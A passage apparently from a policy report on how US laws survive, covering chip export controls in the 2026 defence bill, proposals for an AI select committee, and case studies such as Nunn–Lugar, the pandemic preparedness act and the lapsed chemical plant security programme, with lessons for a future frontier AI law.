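Peters was the main sponsor of this law too. He introduced the first version in 2016 with Cory Gardner, a Colorado Republican, and others. The Senate passed a version in 2017, but the House did not. Peters introduced another version in 2019, which the Senate passed by unanimous consent in July 2020 and the House passed by voice vote in September. Ed Perlmutter, a Colorado Democrat, and Mo Brooks, an Alabama Republican, led the effort in the House.

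The act mostly settled which agency does what. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) forecasts storms and maintains the observations it needs, NASA and the National Science Foundation do research, the Geological Survey monitors the Earth's magnetic field, and the White House science office coordinates their work. The act also created an advisory group drawn from universities, companies and the people who use the forecasts.

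These agencies already had staff, instruments and budgets for the work. NOAA was developing a satellite to watch the Sun when the act passed, and launched it in September 2025. But the catastrophe law gave FEMA a task it had never done. Whether an agency carries out a law probably depends more on whether it was already equipped for the work than on whether the law passed as a standalone bill.

Neither chamber held a recorded vote on PROSWIFT, so its passage is no better evidence of commitment than the catastrophe law's. The two laws show how much one persistent member can accomplish on subjects that most colleagues ignore, but many members reintroduce bills for years without success. Peters also had the advantages of sponsoring bills that imposed almost no costs on companies and of chairing the committee in 2022.

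### Chip controls in the defence bill

The AI measure closest to becoming law in December 2026 would restrict exports of AI chips to China. Its Senate sponsors, Republican Jim Banks of Indiana and Democrat Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, call it the AI OVERWATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version in January by 42 votes to 2, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

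As introduced in the House, the bill would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports. Congress could then block a sale by passing a joint resolution. That power was limited because a president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress would normally want to block a sale that the president's own officials had approved.

The version in the defence negotiations relies less on Congress intervening. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports a ban of at least 18 months on chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200 chips that the administration has allowed some Chinese customers to buy. The sources may be describing different drafts.

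Two other bills are advancing alongside it. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of tracking their location or checking inventories. The MATCH Act would push allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and would let the United States impose its own controls if negotiations failed. Negotiators have softened one provision of the MATCH Act so that companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines, rather than being banned from servicing them.

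On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three bills in the defence bill. Eastland reports that his was the last approval they needed from congressional leaders and committee chairs. Both chambers must still pass the defence bill, and the president must sign it, before any of the three becomes law.

#### The same company, a year earlier

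Banks had tried something similar in 2025. His GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the act, with support from the White House, and negotiators removed the measure from that year's defence bill. At the December hearing, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million fighting the act.

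These attempts are useful to compare because they involved the same sponsor, company and type of bill, but at least two things changed in 2026. In November Nvidia's board began investigating reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted Huang, and leaders of both parties called for tighter controls. Beijing denies the spying allegations. The White House also became more cooperative. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House had contributed provisions to the AI OVERWATCH Act without endorsing the package, and Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips.

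Publicity therefore seems to have helped, as Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts for a bill that an industry opposes. We can't tell how much, because the White House might have changed its position anyway. The House committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act nine months before the scandal, so the bill was ready when leaders wanted to act. The controls had also become cheaper for Nvidia to accept. The company had told investors to expect no revenue from China, and on 30 November, three days before Scott's decision, it announced that some overseas customers would have to use Nvidia's tracking software.

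#### The argument against adding them

Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, opposes adding the chip bills to the defence bill. In 1998 he voted for a defence authorization that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts to avoid the rules. He expects Chinese chipmakers to benefit in the same way, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

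Those sales are weak evidence about the new bills, since Huawei's customers may have bought its chips because of earlier controls, Chinese government policy or growing demand. The satellite example is a better warning about large bills, where a provision that passes with little debate can be as hard to remove as one that Congress argued over for months. Congress didn't give the president authority to relax the satellite rules until the defence authorization for fiscal 2013, more than fourteen years later.

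### Why model safety had no such vehicle

The defence bill can include measures on subjects outside defence. It carried the catastrophe law in 2022. The fiscal 2026 version included limits on American investment in Chinese AI and other technologies, with $150 million to carry them out, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). Negotiators could also add rules for frontier models.

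A must-pass bill helps a measure that is short of time much more than one that lacks agreement, because these additions need wide consent. Negotiators usually ask the committees with authority over a subject to approve an outside bill before adding it, and one chair's refusal can keep it out. Scott was the last person to approve the chip controls.

The chip controls met this test more easily than the FRONTIER Act could. They concern a foreign rival, and the Commerce Department already licenses chip exports, so Congress can name the product, the buyer and the official who must refuse the sale. No House committee had approved the FRONTIER Act by late November, and its two sponsors disagreed over state laws. House Republican leaders had tried to use the defence bill to block state AI laws in late 2025, but gave up in December because they lacked support. Adding model safety to this year's bill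 would have reopened that dispute.

Democrats could get chip controls immediately with Republican votes, but on model safety they had reason to wait for January.

Chip controls may slow a Chinese developer, but they can't replace rules on model safety because they put no duties on an American company whose own model gets out of control. They do show that Congress can act against the wishes of a very rich AI company when leaders of both parties agree, which they don't yet on model safety.

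### Who should own AI in Congress

Asteroid defence falls mostly to the committees that oversee NASA, while nearly every committee has some responsibility for AI because it affects commerce, defence, intelligence, energy, banking and jobs. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, wrote to Senate leaders in September that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). He asked for a select committee, a panel that a chamber sets up for one subject, usually for a limited time. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had made a similar request two weeks earlier.

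After the election, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, put the idea to both candidates for Senate majority leader. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland preferred a joint committee of both chambers, which would work on longer-term proposals while the existing committees handled urgent bills. He promised to pursue basic AI safety legislation within 100 days. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also favours a joint committee, because of the danger from AI systems that do AI research. Chuck Schumer beat Van Hollen on 1 December and hasn't said whether he supports either idea.

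Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own authority. Some also told colleagues that it could complicate work they had already started. Ron Wyden, who will lead the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details, and Bernie Sanders didn't endorse the idea either. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

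The chairs have an obvious motive to protect their own committees, but they also have a reasonable argument. Existing committees have staff who know the subject and the power to send bills to the floor. Congress's previous attempt to work around them went badly. In 2023 Schumer held nine private forums on AI, mostly with outside experts and executives, which produced a roadmap but no law. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that the secrecy helped to stall legislation because the public never learned enough about the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and both explanations are plausible.

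A select committee can help without taking bills away from other committees. In 2023 the House created one on competition with China that had no power to approve legislation. Its Republican chairman and senior Democrat wrote the bill to force the sale of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill by 50 votes to none in March 2024, and Congress passed a revised version the next month as part of a large foreign aid package. But the two parties already largely agreed about China, and a new committee can't create similar agreement on AI.

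The House will probably settle its own committee arrangements soon. National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* says members work out new panels informally after an election and write them into the rules they adopt in January. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, had not ruled out a select committee. Zoe Lofgren, who is due to take over the House science committee, counts AI among her priorities, but she told FedScoop that the politics had become trickier (*House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*).

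The nearest Senate equivalent to Portman and Peters would be Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. They already sponsor the committee's NASA bill together. In October, Cantwell published an AI framework that includes safety standards, continuous testing and reports of serious failures. Cruz told the AP, in a story carried by WFTV, that he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" next year. A bill they wrote together would start in a committee where both parties had a reason to advance it.

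Van Hollen also backed a rule that would speed up votes on bills with support from both parties in committee. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*, these bills would need a two-thirds majority to pass, so Democrats would need as many Republican senators as for a veto override. The rule would save time for a bill that already had broad support, but it wouldn't help one that could attract only the four Republicans needed to end a debate.

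## What keeps a law in force and funded

If Congress passes a law on frontier AI, later Congresses and presidents will decide how long it lasts. A durable law is in force, funded and carried out, but a law can meet one of these conditions and not another. The 2005 asteroid goal has remained in force, but NASA waited years for substantial funding and missed the deadline. Conversely, the federal government still had 214 people working on chemical plant security in fiscal 2024, although the law behind most of that work had expired in July 2023.

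### Why some laws acquire defenders

Most research on legislation stops when the president signs the bill. Patashnik (2008), in *Reforms at Risk*, followed six American reforms after they became law. All were meant to serve the general public. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, calls such reforms the hardest to achieve, because powerful interest groups don't support them and often oppose them. Most of the six were examples of what James Q. Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, and frontier AI oversight would be too.

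Patashnik argues that a reform lasts if it changes who has a stake in the issue. In *Reinventing Reform*, a review of Patashnik's book, Kamarck describes several of his cases that didn't do this. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed tax breaks for a few people to pay for lower rates for everyone, but members of Congress still had the same reasons to hand out new ones. By 2005 they had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code. A 1996 law cut farm subsidies, but crop prices fell and substantial subsidies were back by 2002. Congress repealed a 1988 expansion of Medicare almost at once, because wealthier pensioners objected to paying for coverage they already had.

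Airline deregulation lasted because Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and routes, so airlines that wanted the old protection had no agency to ask for it. The acid rain programme of 1990 gave power companies pollution permits that they could sell, and repeal would have made those permits worthless. This example is now weaker, because a court ruling and new pollution rules wiped out most of the permits' value within a few years of the book's publication, although emissions stayed low.

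A sponsor may also have to give up some durability to get a bill passed. Scheffler (2024) calls these choices "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs" and finds them in the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010. Congress or the courts later repealed or scaled back several of its most important provisions, some before they took effect.

Six cases are too few to show how often programmes die. *After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, estimates this using all 2,059 federal domestic programmes that Congress set up between 1971 and 2003. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that they found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations, especially when control of Congress passed from one party to the other. Programme deaths rose sharply in 1981, Ronald Reagan's first year as president, when Republicans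 also took control of the Senate.

Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that, in this study, a programme's chance of dying or changing substantially was 4 to 5 percent a year during its first decade. Over the whole decade that adds up:

*chance of death or major change within ten years = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)¹⁰ = 34 to 40 percent*

These odds are only a rough guide for AI, because the study covers domestic spending programmes rather than rules that bind companies, and some of the changes were presumably improvements. The finding about party control is more useful. If Democrats pass an AI law in 2027 with only a few Republican votes, it could face a hostile majority in at least one chamber by January 2029, before its rules are fully in place.

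### Dismantling Soviet weapons

The Nunn–Lugar programme survived several such changes. In late 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up with nearly 30,000 nuclear weapons. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, wanted the Pentagon to help pay for securing and destroying them. An earlier plan for $1 billion in aid had collapsed that November, when members were nervous about sending money abroad during a recession. Less than two weeks later the Senate approved the two senators' smaller version, up to $400 million, by 86 votes to 8. As with the ozone treaty, senators were voting on the proposal itself. The House agreed by voice vote, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December.

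At first the Pentagon had to take the money from its other programmes, and it spent the money slowly. Congress then gave the work its own funding, usually $300 million to $500 million a year. After Republicans took over Congress in 1995, those who distrusted aid to the Russian military cut the funding but didn't end the programme.

The results were easy to count, and Lugar published a running scorecard. By 2012 it listed more than 7,600 deactivated warheads, about 900 destroyed intercontinental missiles, 155 bombers and 33 submarines. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996. The scorecard somewhat overstated the programme's effect, because arms treaties would have required Russia to destroy many of those missiles anyway. It also left out the failures. The Pentagon spent nearly $100 million on a plant to dispose of rocket fuel,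 then learned that Russia had used the fuel to launch satellites.

Congress kept funding the programme after that embarrassment, but it couldn't make Russia cooperate. Moscow announced in October 2012 that it would not renew the agreement governing the work, and the agreement expired in June 2013. A narrower arrangement replaced it, but Russia ended most of the remaining cooperation in December 2014, after the annexation of Crimea. By then Congress had allowed the Pentagon to use the programme in other countries, and in 2014 the programme helped to destroy Syria's declared chemical weapons aboard a ship. Congress still provided about $350 million for fiscal 2024, ten years after the programme had lost most of its original task.

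### The pandemic act after COVID-19

The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 is the main federal law on preparing for health emergencies. It covers the national stockpile of medicines, the development of emergency drugs and vaccines, and teams of doctors who can be sent to a disaster. Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2019, each time with changes prompted by recent emergencies (Congressional Research Service, *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2025).

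The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) was next due for renewal by the end of September 2023. Many of its provisions expired on schedule even though COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans, which suggests that alarm about a risk is not enough to keep a law in force. The American Hospital Association reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved renewal bills on party lines that July because Democrats wanted measures against drug shortages. A day later, a Senate committee approved a version that differed in many ways, according to Citeline's *US FDA Gets Wanted Pathogen Program, Manufacturers Get Longer BARDA Contracts*. *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* (Murphy, 2026) attributes the delay partly to the size of the bill.

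Negotiators included a full renewal in a year-end spending deal in December 2024. Donald Trump, then president-elect, and Elon Musk attacked the deal, and Republican leaders replaced it with a much shorter bill that left the renewal out. Attaching a renewal to a must-pass bill can help it become law, but congressional leaders can still drop it before the vote.

The lapse had a limited effect because most of the act authorises spending, and Congress can keep funding a programme after its authorisation expires. It often does, a practice the National Taxpayers Union criticises in *Reform legislation would help sunset outdated federal programs*. Congress has continued to pay for the stockpile and for drug development. A smaller group of legal powers had their own end dates. They let the health department hire staff quickly for disaster teams, let states temporarily move federally funded health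 workers to an emergency, and let drug companies coordinate without breaking competition law. Congress has renewed those powers for months at a time in spending bills.

In March, Reiling reported that many authorities in the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) still depended on temporary extensions (*Twenty years of PAHPA modernization through reauthorization*, 2026). On 24 November, Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced another bill to renew PAHPA (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2026). The bill has almost no time to pass before this Congress ends. The current stopgap runs out on 11 December, and Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists several health programmes among those that need another extension by then.

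Continued funding doesn't guarantee that the work continues either. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. The projects were based on mRNA, the technology behind the most widely used COVID-19 vaccines. The health secretary could do this without any change in the law.

### Chemical plants: 409 votes to 1, and a lapse

Congress created the chemical security programme in a spending bill, and the Department of Homeland Security started it in 2007. Plants with large amounts of certain chemicals had to report them. Those at high risk of a terrorist attack also had to write a security plan and submit to inspections. C&EN's *Plant Security Gains Ground* reports that by mid-2012 the department hadn't approved a single plan. Congress kept the programme going anyway by renewing it every year in the department's spending bill.

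The companies wanted something more permanent before they invested in fences and guards. In 2014 Congress gave the programme its own four-year law, and the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobby, welcomed it, according to C&EN's *Congress Extends Security Program For Chemical Facilities*. By then the department had approved more than 800 plans. Further extensions kept the programme running until July 2023, when it covered about 3,300 sites.

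The House voted 409 to 1 on 25 July 2023 to extend the programme for another two years. The next day Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat behind the space weather and catastrophe laws, asked the Senate to pass the House bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. The Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023) shows that Paul offered to let the extension through if the Senate attached his bill to check every new proposal for overlap with existing programmes. Peters refused because other committees had concerns about Paul's bill, and the programme expired.

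Paul argued that the committee had held no hearing on whether the programme worked, that plants would protect themselves because their insurers required it, and that the rules made it harder for small companies to compete. He also said government auditors had found that much of the programme duplicated others. A 2021 GAO review partly supported this claim. It compared the programme with eight others and found some overlapping requirements in six of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). But it also found possible gaps, because the law exempted some plants.

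The insurance argument is weaker because an owner has good reason to insure a plant but less reason to pay for protecting everyone who lives nearby. In 2025, more than 89 million people lived or worked within two miles of a site using high-risk chemicals. An insurer also can't check employees against the government's terrorist watchlist.

#### What has stopped

CISA, which ran the programme, can no longer inspect plants, enforce their security plans or require them to report their chemicals, according to its *Industry Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Resources*. The watchlist checks also ended. Four months into the lapse, CISA estimated that it had missed about 36,000 checks, or about 300 a day, and that 200 more plants had acquired dangerous chemicals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks*.

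The programme was still defunct in September 2026, when GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) reviewed what had happened since it ended. Staff working on chemical plants had fallen from 214 in fiscal 2024 to 52 a year later, and most on-site visits had been cut back or ended as a result. The number of authorised posts had hardly changed, but three-quarters were vacant. GAO recommended a voluntary way for plants to vet their workers, but the department rejected it. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a specialist blog, reported in January that the administration also planned to eliminate ChemLock, the voluntary advice scheme that remained.

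CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* attributes the lapse largely to Paul. His objection explains why the programme expired that week, with the Senate about to leave for the summer, but doesn't fully explain why it has stayed lapsed for three years. Senate leaders could have scheduled an ordinary vote, which Paul could have delayed for several days but probably not defeated. They evidently chose to spend the time on other business. Since January 2025 Paul has also chaired the committee responsible for the programme, so a new bill would now have to start with him.

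### What separates the survivor from the others

| | Statute | Money | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn–Lugar | In force | Every year | Much of it done before Russia ended cooperation |
| Pandemic act | Many provisions expired in 2023; some powers on short extensions | Mostly continues | Continues, with no agreed measure of success |
| Chemical plant security | Expired in 2023 | Continued at first, then most staff left | Inspections and vetting stopped |

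Countable results probably helped Nunn–Lugar, but the chemical programme shows that results don't decide whether a law is renewed. The programme survived years in which it had approved no plans, then expired when it was working reasonably well. It survived its worst years because it was a line in a spending bill that Congress had to pass. Once it had its own law with its own expiry date, one senator could stop a quick renewal.

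Supporters with a stake in the chemical programme weren't enough to keep it in force either. Dow, BASF and the US Chamber of Commerce all wanted to keep it. In line with Patashnik's argument, the companies that bore its costs had become its defenders, because they had already paid for their security plans and a common standard kept competitors from saving money by skipping them. But they wanted the programme less than reactor owners want their liability cap. A chemical company can operate without federal inspections, and few executives would give up other priorities in Congress to get them back.

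The kind of power that expires matters as much as the expiry date. An agency can keep spending after an authorization lapses if Congress keeps providing the money, but it can't keep giving orders to private companies once its power to do so has ended. Nunn–Lugar and most of the pandemic act pay for work, while the chemical programme imposed requirements on companies. A law on frontier AI would mostly impose requirements too, so an expiry date would be a greater risk for it than for an asteroid survey.

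Three cases can't establish which difference mattered most. Nunn–Lugar also had the Pentagon's budget behind it, and Lugar stayed in the Senate for 21 years after the law passed. The chemical case is still a useful warning because it had nearly every advantage that sponsors of an AI law could hope for, including support from the regulated industry and from all but one of the House members who voted.

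### AI rules without a statute

Federal AI safety policy has mostly relied on measures weaker than a statute. President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring reports on large training runs less than 15 months after it was issued, without needing a vote in Congress.

The US AI Safety Institute lasted longer, in a changed form. The Biden administration set it up inside the Commerce Department in late 2023 to test advanced models. A cross-party bill to give it a basis in law passed the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2024 but lapsed when that Congress ended. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security threats, foreign models and resisting burdensome foreign rules.

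The centre still does part of its original task, testing unreleased American models. The new administration seems to have kept it because it helped with competing with China, which the administration already wanted to do. Similarly, NASA's asteroid search first got substantial money because the agency needed somewhere to send astronauts. An office without a statute can survive a change of president by being useful to the new administration, but the new president decides what the office is for.

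Companies have revised their own promises too. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The next month, days before releasing a model that needed its security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. Each change may have been defensible, since a company learns more about its models and a standard nobody can meet is of little use. But the companies decided for themselves when to change their promises, and the White House accord of September 2026 gives outsiders no power to stop them from doing so again.

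### The case for and against an expiry date

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. It suits AI in one respect, because a rule based on today's training methods may be useless in five years, and Congress can correct it when it votes on renewal. The pandemic act's first two renewals worked this way. Legislators who are unsure about a new power may also accept it for a few years even if they would refuse to make it permanent.

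An expiry date doesn't always lead Congress to review whether a programme works. Paul complained that Congress was about to extend the chemical programme without a single hearing, and he was right about that.

A cybersecurity law from 2015 shows the same problem in a field close to AI. It protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with each other and the government, and it was set to expire after ten years so that it could be revised, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). Legislators were working on a replacement in autumn 2025 when a government shutdown caused the law to lapse, and it lapsed again early in 2026. Congress has since extended it temporarily several times, most recently into December, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).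 Paul is again the main obstacle to a longer renewal, this time over free speech.

The first lapse seems to have had little practical effect on information sharing, but another could matter more. Industry groups told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearing house for finding and fixing vulnerabilities as AI advances, depends on the law's protections.

A sunset clause favours whoever benefits if the law lapses. The liability cap for nuclear accidents has had expiry dates since 1957, and they strengthened Congress's position because reactor owners needed each extension and had to accept new conditions to get it. An expiry date on safety duties weakens Congress's position, since a company that dislikes the duties only has to wait. If Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's seven-year AI testing programme became law in 2027, opponents could let it expire in 2034 without voting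 against it.

Congress could reduce that risk by making the safety duties and any limits on state AI laws expire on the same day. Companies that wanted to keep the limits would then have a reason to support renewing the duties, though they would surely ask for weaker duties in return. Congress could also set a review date instead of an expiry date, as the Cotton–Klobuchar bill on DNA screening does. The rules could then change with the technology, and the old ones would stay in force if Congress did nothing. But members who dislike a permanent regulator would be less likely to vote for such a law.
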